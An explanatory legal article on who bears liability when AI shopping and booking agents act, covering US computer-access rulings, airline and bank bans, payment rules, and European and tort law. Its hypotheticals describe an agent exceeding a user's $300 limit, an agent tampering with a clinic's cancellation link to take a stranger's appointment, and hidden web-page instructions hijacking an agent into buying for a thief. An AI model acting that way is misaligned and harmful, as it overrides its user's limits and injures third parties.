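| Software | What contacted the website | Result under the CFAA |
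|---|---|---|
| BrandTotal's extension | Nothing extra: it collected data the site had already sent to the user's computer | No access by the company |
| Perplexity's Assistant | The user's browser, following Perplexity's instructions | The user accessed the site, in the court's preliminary view |
| Power Ventures | The company's own systems | The company was liable |
| An agent on its provider's cloud computer | A computer that the provider runs | Undecided |

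The last row matters most for current products. Dots, Muse and Instinct all work from cloud computers, so their makers can't rely on the fact that helped Perplexity most. Someone who runs OpenClaw on her own laptop is closer to the Comet user's position. Cooley advises developers that agents carry more risk if they don't relay their traffic through the user's computer.

It is odd for the law to distinguish between a browser on a laptop and one in a data centre, since the user asks for the same thing and the shop sells her the same thing either way. But a court applying a law against breaking into computers has to identify who went in, and it can at least check where the requests came from.

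The court also left room for a different result if an agent has more autonomy or its provider has more control over it. A dot can start work without a request, which makes it harder to describe every website visit as the user's.

The court also based its narrow reading on the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve doubts about a criminal law in the defendant's favour. It feared that Amazon's interpretation could make users themselves criminally liable for using an AI-assisted browser.

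Amazon also had weak evidence that it needed an urgent order. It argued that the Assistant might not choose the best price or product, but the court found this too abstract and was not persuaded by Amazon's cybersecurity concerns. Those findings depend on the evidence in this case, so a company with records of agents damaging accounts might do better.

### Where the ruling leaves the user

A website that can't use the CFAA can still set limits on access by contract. In a footnote, the court said its decision doesn't stop Amazon from regulating access through terms of service for its users. In an earlier dispute between LinkedIn and the data company hiQ, the Ninth Circuit held that automated collection of public LinkedIn pages was not access "without authorization". But the district court later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and according to Ropes & Gray, the case ended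 with $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction against hiQ.

In Amazon's case, the customer is the one who agreed to the terms for users. In a comment at the end of McCarthy's post, Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, asks whether Amazon could now sue her, including under the CFAA. If she is the one who accessed the site, and Amazon forbids agents, her access might seem unauthorised.

A CFAA claim against an ordinary shopper would probably fail. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that someone who is allowed to see information on a computer doesn't exceed their authorised access by using it for an improper purpose. A user who signs in to her own account sees only what Amazon already lets her see. Buying a suitcase is also unlikely to cause the $5,000 of loss that such a claim usually requires. A contract claim is more plausible, but closing her account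 would be much cheaper for Amazon than suing her.

The court did not decide whether a user who accesses a site through an agent must also answer for whatever the agent does there. It wrote that it was not addressing whether Perplexity can avoid liability for the Assistant's actions "in other contexts, including tort claims" (torts are civil wrongs such as negligence).

The conclusion doesn't follow from the reasoning either, because calling the agent a tool doesn't settle who should bear the loss, as in agency law. If a driver follows a satnav into a river, she did the driving, but she may still have a claim against the company that made the map.

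### United's ban on personal agents

Three months after the ruling, United Airlines tried to keep agents out by contract. *United Restricts Access for Third-Party AI Agents* (2026), published on 11 November 2026, announced a ban on unauthorised personal AI agents, both on United's own website and app and through travel agencies and aggregators. A user therefore can't avoid the ban by having her agent book through a travel site. CBS News' *United Airlines bans AI agents from booking flights on behalf of travelers* (2026) names Muse and dots as examples of agents people now use for such tasks.

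United gives three reasons:

- Sharing a login with an agent can expose sensitive information.
- An agent may make purchases, change an account or spend frequent-flyer miles when the customer didn't intend it.
- Automated actions could break federal aviation rules. At check-in, for example, a human has to acknowledge that the bags contain no banned substances such as explosives.

The Instinct user's cancelled flight gives the second reason some support. The third is a sound argument for leaving check-in to the passenger, since an agent that hasn't seen the suitcase can't honestly say what is in it, but it has little bearing on who should buy the ticket.

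United's new contract wording is also broader than its reasons justify. *United Airlines Bans "AI Agents," Claims It's To "Protect Customers"* (Schlappig, 2026) quotes the addition to the contract of carriage, the terms passengers accept when they book. The addition prohibits using AI agents "to make, modify or service a Ticket" or to purchase any service or product. The definition of an AI agent includes AI-enabled browsers and applies "whether or not Passenger or another individual supervises or approves its actions". A user whose agent books a flight therefore breaks the rule even if she checks the flight and approves the payment with her fingerprint, although her approval removes much of the risk of an unintended purchase.

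The definition also covers software that only searches for flights, and Schlappig warns that it could apply to tools that look for seats bookable with miles. But the prohibition itself mentions tickets and purchases, not searching, so a user could probably have an agent find the nine o'clock flight to Portland and then buy the ticket herself.

Under United Airlines' *Contract of Carriage Document* (2025), an earlier version of the terms, a passenger accepts the contract "by purchasing a ticket or accepting transportation". If that wording still applies, an agent that buys a United ticket binds the user to the ban and breaks it at the same time. The user might argue that she never saw the terms, but boarding the plane would also count as acceptance.

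*AI Booking Agents Banned by United Airlines* (Cross, 2026) reports that United has reserved the right to cancel any reservation made in breach. The announcement doesn't mention refunds, although it promises guidance on where customers can get help if an agent does something unintended. Even a full refund might not cover the user's loss. If United cancelled a $164 ticket on Friday morning and the only remaining seat cost $400, she would have to pay $236 more or miss the dinner.

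It is unclear how often United will find such bookings, because an agent working in the user's own browser can look very much like the user unless it identifies itself. Under a general ban, agents that identified themselves with the signed tokens South and colleagues propose would be the easiest to block. Perplexity's refusal to identify the Assistant shows how a ban can encourage companies to hide their agents.

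Airlines also have a commercial motive for refusing agents. Cross reports that United's chief executive, Scott Kirby, wants to avoid a new intermediary between the airline and its customers. Aviation Week's *AI Airline Retailing* describes a wider fear that airlines will lose influence over prices, extras and loyalty if agents control booking. An airline that sells directly can offer a better seat or a checked bag, and it avoids the commissions that providers such as Instinct plan to charge.

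### Should users have a right to delegate?

Letting websites refuse every agent can hurt customers. An agent that compares all the airlines can find a cheaper flight than one that has to skip United, and a large shop can use a ban to protect its own agent, such as Amazon's Buy for Me, from competition. But websites have to deal with the traffic, fraud and disputed orders that agents cause, and they can't easily inspect software that someone else runs.

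*Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) treats a company's refusal to deal with a user's agent as a question of who should control how a person uses her own account. It defines a delegation right as an account holder's authority to let software use privileges she already has. She must be able to revoke that authority, and the software must act as her representative and do nothing she couldn't do herself. The right would not cover bypassing security checks or ignoring limits on how fast a program may send requests.

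The economic model has three parties: a user, an agent provider and a platform such as an airline's website. Each party invests before the three bargain over the gains. The model divides those gains by the Shapley value, which gives each party the average amount it adds across all the orders in which the three could join the deal.

In a hypothetical example, adapting an agent to an airline's website would create $12 million of value if the airline, the agent's provider and its users all cooperated. The provider and users, treated as one party, would first have to spend $9 million.

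If the airline can veto agents, the users, the provider and the airline must all take part to create any value. Whoever joins last therefore adds the full $12 million, and each party is last in a third of the possible orders, so each receives $4 million. The users and the provider together expect $8 million back on a $9 million investment, so they don't invest, even though the project is worth $12 million. Economists call this the hold-up problem.

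Now suppose users have a right to delegate, and the agent could create $6 million without the airline's cooperation. The airline then adds only $6 million by joining last, so its share falls to $2 million. The users and the provider expect $10 million and go ahead.

But the airline's smaller share also gives it less reason to invest in the systems that agents use. The provider may neglect safety too, because other people bear some of the harm. It would not spend $3 million on a safeguard that prevents $5 million of harm if it would bear only $1 million of that harm itself.

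Zhang and Xu prefer a third arrangement, certified delegation, in which an agent would earn protected access by meeting requirements such as explicit authorisation from the user, records that others can audit, limits on requests and minimal use of data. A website could not refuse a certified agent merely because it is software, but it could still block uncertified agents. They think the case for platform control is stronger where privacy or harm to other people is the main concern, so a social network that holds friends' messages might keep more control than a shop.

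The paper's simulations use chosen values, so they illustrate how a veto could discourage investment but don't estimate how much any real veto has done so. Investors valued Instinct highly while websites were largely free to block it, so the risk of exclusion has not stopped investment in agents, though it may have redirected some of it.

Certification would address United's security concerns much better than its commercial ones. If a certified agent could book a flight safely, United would have to accept it, even if the airline lost some influence over its customers. That seems a reasonable trade-off for letting people choose their own assistant, provided the airline doesn't also have to pay the assistant's commission. Certification would be harder to apply to OpenClaw, because each user can set it up differently at home and it has no single provider to test.

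American law already partly supports the user on health records, through its rules on information blocking, but United can ban an agent for trying to buy a ticket.

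## Who pays when an agent buys or books the wrong thing?

When an agent books the wrong flight, the airline will normally expect the user to pay. Even if she has a binding contract with the airline, she may be able to get her money back from the airline, her bank or the agent's provider, for example under a guarantee from her card company.

### How a contract forms when nobody reads it

Almost every American state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model statute from 1999, though New York has its own law. Section 14 covers "electronic agents", the Act's term for programs that start or answer a transaction without a person reviewing each step. Under Minnesota's version (Minnesota Revisor of Statutes, *325L.14 Automated Transactions*), two such programs can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did. This covers a user's agent buying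 a ticket through an airline's online checkout. A program can also form a contract with a person, such as a hotel clerk who answers an agent's email.

The federal E-SIGN Act also accepts contracts formed by software agents, but leaves open when an agent's action is attributable to the user. UETA, however, attributes an electronic order to a person if it was that person's act. Its drafters regarded software as the user's tool, so they counted what it does as the user's act.

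The drafters were thinking of programs such as one that reorders stock when a warehouse runs low. The owner of that program chooses the product and the quantity in advance, so it's easy to call the order hers. A user who asks for a "cheap" flight leaves much more for the agent to decide. The drafters foresaw that artificial intelligence might make electronic agents more autonomous and expected courts to adapt, but they didn't say how.

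Section 14 also leaves the terms of the contract to ordinary law. A user can't cancel a ticket just because no human read the fare conditions, but she can still argue fraud or mistake.

### Correcting a mistake

UETA's own rule on errors, in section 10, is narrow. Suppose a person buying one ticket types "11" by accident, and the airline's site takes the order without showing her a summary or letting her change it. She can undo the purchase if she tells the airline promptly after discovering the error, follows its reasonable instructions for returning the tickets, and hasn't benefited from them. The airline can't remove this right in its terms.

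The rule covers an error "made by the individual" in dealing with someone else's electronic agent. If the user's own agent types "11", the individual has made no error, at least on a literal reading. Her lawyer could reasonably reply that the Act treats the agent's order as hers, so it should treat the agent's mistake as hers too. But this argument probably wouldn't undo many purchases. Most checkouts give the buyer a chance to correct the order on a final page showing the flight, the number of passengers and the price, and the agent saw that page even if the user didn't.

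Outside section 10, American contract law sometimes releases one party from a contract because of her own mistake. This usually requires that the other side caused the mistake or had reason to know of it, or that enforcing the contract would be unconscionable. She must also not have taken on the risk of that mistake. An airline has reason to suspect a mistake if an agent orders 40 seats on the same flight for the same passenger, but not if it orders one seat at the advertised price.

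### Whose knowledge counts when programs trade

Deciding what a party "knew" is harder when only its software was involved. Singapore's highest court faced this problem in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 used a program to trade on it. In April 2017, Quoine failed to update part of its system, which cut off the market prices the exchange relied on. B2C2's program then sold ether for bitcoin at about 250 times the going rate, to customers whose positions the exchange was automatically closing. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

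Quoine argued that the buyers had traded by mistake and that B2C2 must have known it. Four of the five judges looked at the programmer's state of mind, because the programs only did what their code determined. They asked whether he had written the program knowing that trades at such a price could only come from a mistake, and intending to exploit it. He had instead included the extreme price as a fallback for when market data ran out, so the contracts stood and Quoine was liable for cancelling them.

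Jonathan Mance, the dissenting judge, would have allowed Quoine to reverse the trades because a reasonable trader, on learning of them, would have recognised an obvious error at once.

Suppose an airline accidentally offers a $2,000 seat for $20 and a user's agent buys it. The majority's test is hard to apply here, since the engineers who trained the model never considered that fare, and its code doesn't fix its response in advance as a trading program's does. Mance's test works better for a personal agent because it depends only on the facts of the sale and how an ordinary person would react to them. A court might also find that the agent wrote "this looks like a pricing error" in its log before buying, which could count against the user even if nobody can say that the model knew anything.

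The Model Law on Automated Contracting, which the United Nations trade-law body UNCITRAL adopted in 2024, takes an approach closer to Mance's. It has no legal force until a country enacts it. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, it attributes an automated system's action to the person who uses the system to take it. But if the user could not reasonably have expected the action, and the other party knew or should have known that she didn't expect it, the other party can't rely on it. The user would probably not be bound by the order for 40 seats. She would still be bound by a single ticket at twice her budget, because the airline never saw the budget.

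### When the business's software makes the mistake

A business's own software can also cost it money. In November 2022, after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot told him that he could buy a full-price ticket and apply for the discount within 90 days. According to another page on the site, which the chatbot linked to, the airline didn't give the discount after travel. Moffatt bought the tickets, flew and applied for the discount, but Air Canada refused.

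In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees. Air Canada had suggested that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. It also saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the site against another.

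Moffatt won the case because the airline had negligently given him false information on which he reasonably relied, although people often cite it as one in which a chatbot made a contract for a company. The decision doesn't bind other courts, but its reasoning is hard to dispute, and it protects a user who acts on what an airline's chatbot tells her. The outcome is less clear if her agent talks to the chatbot, because the airline could argue that she relied on the agent's summary instead of the chatbot's words. A saved transcript would make her case much stronger, as Moffatt's screenshot did for his.

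The reasoning also makes it harder for a user to deny responsibility for her agent's purchase when an airline asks for payment. But Air Canada chose what to put on its website and could test it, while a user can do little to inspect or change her agent. That difference is a better argument for making the agent's provider pay than for making the airline give up the sale.

### What counts as an unauthorised payment

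A user whose contract with the airline is binding may still ask her bank for the money back. American law protects her most when the payment was "unauthorised", a term it defines differently for credit cards and for payments from a bank account.

Under the Truth in Lending Act, use of a credit card is unauthorised if someone other than the cardholder uses it without "actual, implied, or apparent authority" and the cardholder gets no benefit. These three kinds of authority come from agency law. The cardholder owes at most $50 for unauthorised use, and the card issuer has to prove that a disputed use was authorised.

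The Electronic Fund Transfer Act covers debit cards and other electronic payments from a consumer's bank account. Under the Act, a payment doesn't count as unauthorised if the consumer gave the person who made it her card, code or other means of access, unless she had already told the bank that this person's payments were no longer authorised. This exception may apply to a user whose agent broke her instructions, even though only actual authority counts under the Act, which seems to help her.

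Under federal regulators' official commentary on both Acts, a cardholder who lends her card to a relative or colleague is liable for what they spend, even beyond the agreed amount, until she notifies the bank. A court might treat an AI agent as her tool, in which case she made the payment herself, or compare it to the relative who overspent, but she bears the loss either way. The commentary also suggests telling the bank, as well as the provider, when she stops using an agent that has her card details.

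A thief can cost her more on a debit card than on a credit card. If someone steals her debit card or code, she owes at most $50 if she reports it within two business days of finding out, and up to $500 if she reports it later. If she still hasn't reported it 60 days after the bank sends a statement showing the first theft, she can also lose everything the thief takes from then until she does. The money also leaves her account straight away, whereas a credit-card dispute is about a bill she hasn't paid yet.

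Credit-card holders also have a right to dispute billing errors, such as goods that never arrived, if they write to the issuer within 60 days of the statement. An unwanted ticket is not normally a billing error, because the airline has delivered what the agent ordered.

### Three ways to buy the wrong $600 ticket

Suppose a user in Boston gives her agent a credit card number on Wednesday for her Friday trip to Portland, and a $600 non-refundable ticket appears on her bill. Who pays for the ticket depends on how the charge came about.

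| What happened | Who probably bears the loss under US law | How sure this is |
|---|---|---|
| The agent ignored a $300 limit | The user, unless the provider or a card guarantee pays | Fairly sure that the bank needn't pay, unsure about the provider |
| The agent misread "cheap" | The user | Very sure |
| A thief took over the agent | The card issuer or the business that took the payment, apart from up to $50 | Very sure if the thief stole the card details, less sure if he tricked the agent |

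In the first version, the user wrote "under $300", but neither the airline nor the bank saw that message. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) notes that a bank may see what an agent spent without seeing what the shopper authorised. Her claim against the provider is stronger because she can show her instruction alongside the receipt. She has lost about $300, the amount above her limit, if she takes the flight, or the full $600 if the ticket is useless to her.

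The provider's terms may limit what she can recover. OpenAI's terms of use from December 2024 capped its total liability to a user at the greater of $100 and what the user had paid for the service in the previous 12 months. A user paying $20 a month could recover at most $240, unless a court refused to apply the cap. If she had instead set the $300 limit on a card token and a larger payment still went through, she could blame a company that had promised to enforce the limit.

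In the second version, she wrote only "cheap". $600 might be the lowest fare left two days before departure. She can't show that the agent broke an instruction, so her claim against the provider is weak too. A federal rule requires airlines either to let customers cancel for free within 24 hours or to hold a fare for that long without payment, but only for bookings made at least a week before departure. If the dinner had been ten days away, she might have had until the next day to notice the mistake.

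The Los Angeles man who was charged $200 for a restaurant table Instinct booked would fall somewhere between these two versions, depending on what he had asked for.

In the third version, a thief steals the card number from the agent's storage and buys himself a ticket. He has no authority and the user gets no benefit, so this is ordinary card fraud, and most large issuers waive even the $50. The case is harder if he instead puts hidden instructions on a web page, and her agent reads them and buys the ticket for him. The bank could compare the agent to the relative who exceeded her authority. The user could reply that the thief really started the payment, and the official commentary counts payments obtained through fraud as unauthorised. Her argument seems stronger, since she never gave the thief access to anything, but it is much less certain than if he had stolen the card number.

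In *What do you do when your AI agent hallucinates with your money?*, Lichtenberg (2026) gives the example of an agent that loses $10,000 on an unauthorised bet when its user only wanted to exchange currency. According to the article, nobody currently has to pay the user back. That is roughly right for an agent's own mistakes but would be wrong for theft. Even when the agent made the mistake, a court might still hold a provider liable.

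### Banks put the risk on customers

In the autumn of 2026, several of the largest American banks changed their rules on agents, and some first tried to keep them out. In October, Citi said that outside agents may not log in to customers' accounts or carry out transactions in its digital banking services, though customers can still grant some companies read-only access. Bank of America limited agents' access to deposits while it works out who is liable for payments that AI authorises, and JPMorgan Chase said it would block agents too. Albu (2026) adds a commercial reason in *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts*. American banks have told regulators that agents could move customers' idle deposits to products that pay more interest.

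In November, banks revised their terms of service to cover agents. Wells Fargo's new section took effect on 24 November and covers about 70 million digital customers. It says anything an agent submits is "deemed to have been initiated and authorized directly by you, without further verification", as quoted by Faisal (2026) in *Wells Fargo's New Rule*. Citi's revised terms go further and treat whatever an agent does as the customer's own act, even if someone has hacked the agent, according to 송 (2026) in *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다*, an article on the South Korean site Wikitree. PNC and Citizens made similar changes. Colliander (2026), in *Bankerna*, points out that the banks are tightening these terms while building their own AI assistants.

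These clauses change little for an agent's own mistakes, because a customer who gave her agent access was probably liable already. But they conflict with federal law when they cover theft. A bank can't use a contract to take away a consumer's rights under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act or raise the $50 limit on her liability for a stolen credit card. Nor can it make her pay more for a stolen debit card because she was careless with it. A customer who authorised an agent hasn't authorised whoever hacks it, even if the bank says it is only describing what she authorised.

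The clauses may still discourage claims, since a customer who reads that she is liable may never file one. They also matter more for small businesses. Wells Fargo's section includes its business banking services, while the federal protection for electronic transfers covers only accounts held mainly for personal or household purposes.

PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (8 December 2026) reports that the state is examining whether major banks are unfairly making customers bear losses caused by AI agents. The terms covering hacked agents look the easiest to challenge.

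Banks' rules for cards differ from their rules for accounts. JPMorgan blocks purchases by agents that have a customer's card number, while agents already shop with cards from Bank of America, Capital One and Citi, according to PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Stops AI Agents From Using Customer Credit Cards* (2026). The payments company Stripe gets agents' purchases through with a one-time virtual card. Merchants complain that the virtual card counts as a commercial card and costs them more to accept.

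Several banks, including Bank of America, Capital One and ING, have also warned shoppers to think about what permissions they give an AI. KSL's *Your AI can shop for you* (2026) reports their view that a user who authorised an AI to buy things may have to pay for a purchase even if the AI misunderstood her.

### American Express's cover for agents' errors

In April 2026, American Express announced a more generous policy, Amex Agent Purchase Protection, which would reimburse customers for an agent's mistakes. According to Nilson Report's *Amex to Protect Cardholders Against AI Agent Errors*, fully autonomous agents might make errors such as buying the wrong size or using the wrong merchant.

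According to the summary terms in American Express' *The next generation of commerce*, a claim would have to meet these conditions:

- The customer has a US credit card issued by American Express.
- The agent is registered with the company and uses its software kit for agents.
- The agent has sent American Express the customer's "authenticated purchase intent", a record of what she wanted to buy that she has confirmed.
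- The purchase differs from that record.
- She has first tried to return the item, where that is possible.

The cover would then include the full price and other reasonable costs that the error caused directly. American Express can refuse a claim if the intent was subjective or impossible to verify, and gives "best" and "really nice" as examples.

If the user's confirmed record had a $300 limit, the first of the three tickets is almost exactly what this cover is for. A claim for the second would probably fail, because "cheap" is nearly as subjective as "best". "Soon" is too, so a user who asks for a dermatologist would be safer giving a date. The cover therefore helps most with requests that were already clear, and much less with the vague ones people tend to make. This restriction is understandable, because without it the company would have to judge whether $600 is cheap, and some customers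 would change their minds and blame the agent.

According to Fortune (2026), American Express's head of innovation, Luke Gebb, justified the cost by saying he expects that agents will improve and that customers who feel safe will spend more through the company. American Express also argues that it will face fewer disputes because it gives payment credentials only to agents it has verified.

It isn't clear whether customers can use this protection yet. The company described it as coming "in the future" and reserved the right to change the terms. In November, Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* (2026) called American Express the only card provider currently offering protection against incorrect AI purchases. But ChatGPT Wallet is the company's first product built on the software kit, and *ChatGPT Wallet rolls out to more American Express cardholders* (Apetrei, 2026)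 mentions only the benefits and protections that already come with each card.

Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet With Amex, Mastercard and Visa* (2026) reports that the wallet began reaching ChatGPT Plus subscribers with American Express cards in December. OpenAI leaves returns and customer service to the shop, and the announcement the article summarises gives a defective item as its example of an eligible dispute. A working product that the user didn't want is a different case, because the shop that delivered it has done nothing wrong.

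Approving each cart in the wallet prevents some wrong purchases but makes the rest harder to dispute. If a user asks for a ticket under $300 but approves a $600 cart with her fingerprint, the bank has a record that she authorised $600. Even a guarantee like American Express's might not help, because the purchase matches what she confirmed. Her original request would help only if the company counted it as part of her confirmed intent.

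Kiplinger suggests giving an agent a separate checking account with a small balance. This limits how much the agent can waste, but the rules for bank accounts protect purchases less than those for credit cards. A credit card with a low limit also limits the waste, and it gives the user better rights if it is stolen.

### European and British rules

A shopper whose agent buys the wrong kettle online is much better protected in Europe than in the United States. The EU's Consumer Rights Directive generally lets her withdraw from an online purchase within 14 days of delivery without giving a reason, so nobody needs to establish what she told her agent. She may have to pay for return postage. Britain kept a similar right after leaving the EU. US federal law gives shoppers no general right to return online purchases, so most depend on the shop's own policy.

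Since 19 June 2026, EU businesses that sell through a website or app have also had to provide a clear online function for withdrawing from a contract where the right to withdraw applies. An agent could use it to undo its own mistake. But the buyer of a download loses this right by agreeing to immediate delivery and acknowledging that doing so ends the right, and an agent might tick the box for this at checkout without telling the user.

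The right of withdrawal doesn't help with the flight to Portland or the dermatologist, because the directive's withdrawal rules don't apply to passenger transport or healthcare. Hotels, hire cars, restaurant tables and event tickets for a particular date are also exempt, because a business may be unable to resell a room or a table after a late cancellation. Since Instinct's users spend so much on travel, these exceptions exclude a large share of what agents do.

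One EU rule that does cover flights requires the order button to make clear that pressing it creates an obligation to pay. If the business gets this wrong, the consumer isn't bound. The rule assumes that the consumer reads the button. If only her agent read it, she could argue that she never acknowledged the obligation, but the airline would reply that it labelled the button correctly and that she chose to have an agent press it. The airline's argument seems better, since the airline did everything the rule requires.

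European payment law gives slightly more protection to a user whose agent ignored a €300 limit. A payment counts as authorised only if the payer consented to it in the way she and her bank agreed. The bank can't prove consent just by showing that someone used her card details. If she approved a €600 payment in her banking app, she has almost certainly consented. If the agent used a stored card and the bank never asked her, she can argue that she agreed to no more than €300. The bank may answer that she was grossly negligent in giving the agent her details, which could leave her with the whole loss. But if the bank didn't require strong authentication, which usually means two separate proofs of identity, she owes nothing for an unauthorised payment unless she acted fraudulently. The outcome in court when an agent exceeds its instructions is less certain than in the United States.

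When a thief is responsible for a payment, the bank must normally refund it by the end of the next business day. The user loses at most €50 in the EU, or £35 in Britain, unless she committed fraud or was grossly negligent.

European and British law also have a refund rule that might help with a vague request. If a payer authorises a card payment without knowing the exact amount, and the business then takes more than she could reasonably have expected, she has eight weeks to ask her bank for a refund. Lawmakers wrote the rule with cases like hotel and car-hire bills in mind. A user who told her agent to buy something "cheap" never saw an exact amount either, so the rule's wording seems to cover her. The bank would reply that the agent accepted an exact price at the checkout and that its acceptance counts as hers. If courts accepted the user's argument, they would have to decide what price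 she could reasonably have expected when she asked for something "cheap".

British credit-card law, like the American version, relies on agency. Under the Consumer Credit Act 1974, a cardholder isn't liable for misuse by someone who isn't acting as her agent, but she can be liable for all the losses caused by a person who had the card with her consent. For items priced above £100 and up to £30,000, the Act also makes the card issuer share responsibility when a seller breaks a contract or misleads a customer. A British customer in Moffatt's position could therefore claim against the card company as well as the airline. The protection depends on a direct link between the cardholder, the issuer and the seller, so she could lose it if her AI agent's provider paid the airline and then charged her.

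## Who is liable when an agent harms someone else?

When an agent's purchase goes wrong, a contract or the card rules usually settle who bears the loss. Someone who never dealt with the agent but is harmed by it has no contract to rely on and has to use tort law, which determines when one person must compensate another for harm.

Suppose a user asks her agent to get her in to see a dermatologist soon, but the clinic has nothing free for six weeks. Patients can cancel through a link that ends in their booking number. The agent changes the number, reaches a stranger's Thursday appointment, cancels it and books the slot for its user. The stranger finds out when he arrives and has to wait six weeks for a new appointment. In the mild version, he loses half a day's pay ($120). In the serious version, his mole is a melanoma, and the delay means he needs an extra $60,000 of treatment.

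### Four ways to claim

The table gives the stranger's main options under American law.

| Claim | What he has to show | How it would probably go |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence by the user | She didn't take reasonable care, and this caused harm she could have foreseen | Weak, unless she had some warning |
| Negligence by the provider | The same about the company | Reasonable in the serious version, if he can get the company's records |
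| Vicarious liability | The agent committed a wrong while working for somebody, as an employee might | Very weak, because software can't be an employee |
| Product liability | The agent was a defective product, and the defect injured him | Good in the serious version, if the court accepts that the agent is a product |

The California Legislature's analysis of a 2025 AI bill sets out the elements of negligence. The defendant must have owed the claimant a duty of care and breached it, and the breach must have been both the actual and the proximate cause of the harm. A breach is an actual cause if the harm would not have happened without it. To be a proximate cause, it must also be connected closely enough to the harm, which mostly means that a reasonable person could have foreseen the harm.

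A user who sends an ordinary request through a mainstream agent has probably taken reasonable care. American judges sometimes test this by comparing the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent. Leaving it out is careless if

*cost of the precaution < probability of the harm × size of the harm.*

Suppose one errand in a million ends in a cancellation like this, with an average loss of $20,000. The expected harm is two cents per errand, too little to expect the user to watch the agent for ten minutes to avoid it. But a provider that runs 100 million errands a year can expect 100 such cancellations, which cost strangers $2 million. If a $200,000 program could prevent them by checking that a booking is in the user's name before cancelling it, the provider looks careless for leaving it out.

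The user is more likely to be liable if she told the agent to get an appointment "whatever it takes", or if she kept using it after it had cancelled someone else's booking. A court could also expect more care from a user who runs OpenClaw at home, because she makes some choices that a provider would otherwise make, such as whether the agent needs confirmation before it acts.

If the stranger sues the provider, he has to show what the company should have done differently. Solicitors Journal points out that reasonable care is hard to define for a system whose behaviour its operator can't really predict. He would need the company's test results and incident reports. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) reports that AI companies have disclosed several cases of their models hacking outside systems. These disclosures help him, because a provider can no longer easily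 claim that nobody expected an agent to tamper with a website. The provider's terms of use wouldn't protect it either, because a cap on what it owes its user doesn't bind a stranger.

In the mild version, he probably gets nothing from either of them. Negligence law rarely compensates a purely financial loss, and few people would sue over $120. He may have a better claim against the clinic, which had a duty to him as its patient and let anyone cancel a visit by changing a number.

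Vicarious liability makes an employer pay for wrongs that an employee commits in the course of the job, even if the employer did nothing wrong. Solicitors Journal reports that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of lawyers and academics, found this rule difficult to apply to AI because an AI system isn't a legal person. The taskforce's July 2026 statement on English law, which isn't binding, also says that an employer may still be liable for harm caused by a human employee's use of AI at work.

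A court that extended the rule by analogy would have to decide how far the agent had strayed from its job. Employers generally pay when an employee makes a minor detour, but not when he abandons the job for his own purposes, which lawyers call a frolic. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) compares an agent that drifts from its user's plan to an employee on a frolic or detour. Here the agent cancelled the appointment to finish the errand, so it looks more like an overzealous employee than one on a frolic. That points towards liability, but the court would still have to decide who counts as the employer. Employers are usually made to pay because they control the work and can spread its costs, and both reasons fit the provider much better than the user.

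Product liability concerns the product more than the maker's conduct, and an injured bystander can claim as well as a buyer. In many American states, the stranger could prove a defect by showing that the maker could reasonably have used a safer design, such as one with the name check. He would first have to persuade the court that the agent is a product and not a service. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida let product claims against the chatbot company Character Technologies proceed where they concerned the design of its app. That was an early ruling, and other courts may disagree. Product liability also normally requires injury or property damage, so it would not cover the lost pay.

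### California's rule on autonomy

Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that it "autonomously caused the harm". Counsel Stack's *California § 1714.46* confirms that the law is in force. Defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability and present evidence that someone else was at fault, according to the text in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*.

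In the stranger's case, neither the user nor the provider could avoid liability by arguing that the agent acted on its own. *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (Office of Assemblymember Krell, 2025) calls the rule "a simple but powerful guardrail". That description is fair, but the rule isn't enough to win a case, because the stranger still has to prove negligence or a defect. The provider could also argue that no reasonable company would have expected a model to alter a cancellation link. This argument is close to the one the rule forbids, and courts will have to decide where the line between them falls.

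### The EU's revised Product Liability Directive

According to Solicitors Journal, the European Union's revised Product Liability Directive treats software and AI systems as products, whether they stand alone or form part of a device. The maker is liable if a defect causes damage, and the claimant doesn't have to prove fault.

A product is defective under the directive if it isn't as safe as people are entitled to expect, and a court would probably find an agent defective if it cancels other people's medical appointments. But the directive covers only death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss of data that isn't used for professional purposes. A European stranger could therefore claim for the melanoma but not for the wasted half-day. He could also claim if an agent deleted his family photographs.

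The provider of a free agent, such as Instinct, can still be liable. But the directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, which may protect the programmers behind OpenClaw.

The new rules apply to products that reach the market from 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for EU countries to write them into national law. A directive doesn't by itself impose duties on private companies, so a claimant in a country that misses the deadline may find it harder to bring a claim. OpenAI brought dots to the European Economic Area on 2 December, so it could argue that the version launched that week falls under the 1985 directive, which didn't clearly cover software. That argument would weaken as the product changed, because a substantially modified product can count as a new one.

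### Bills in the US Congress

The Trump administration prefers existing liability law to new rules. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reports that few precedents establish who must pay for damage by a rogue agent, or how careful its developer has to be. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, describes one possible gap in existing law, which arises because the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act requires intent. A person who deliberately opened a stranger's booking might commit a crime, but when an agent opens it, the user never intended it and a court can't establish that the software did. Stanciuc also quotes the law professor Gabriel Weil, who warns that an agent might do something criminal by human standards without anyone having to answer for it in court.

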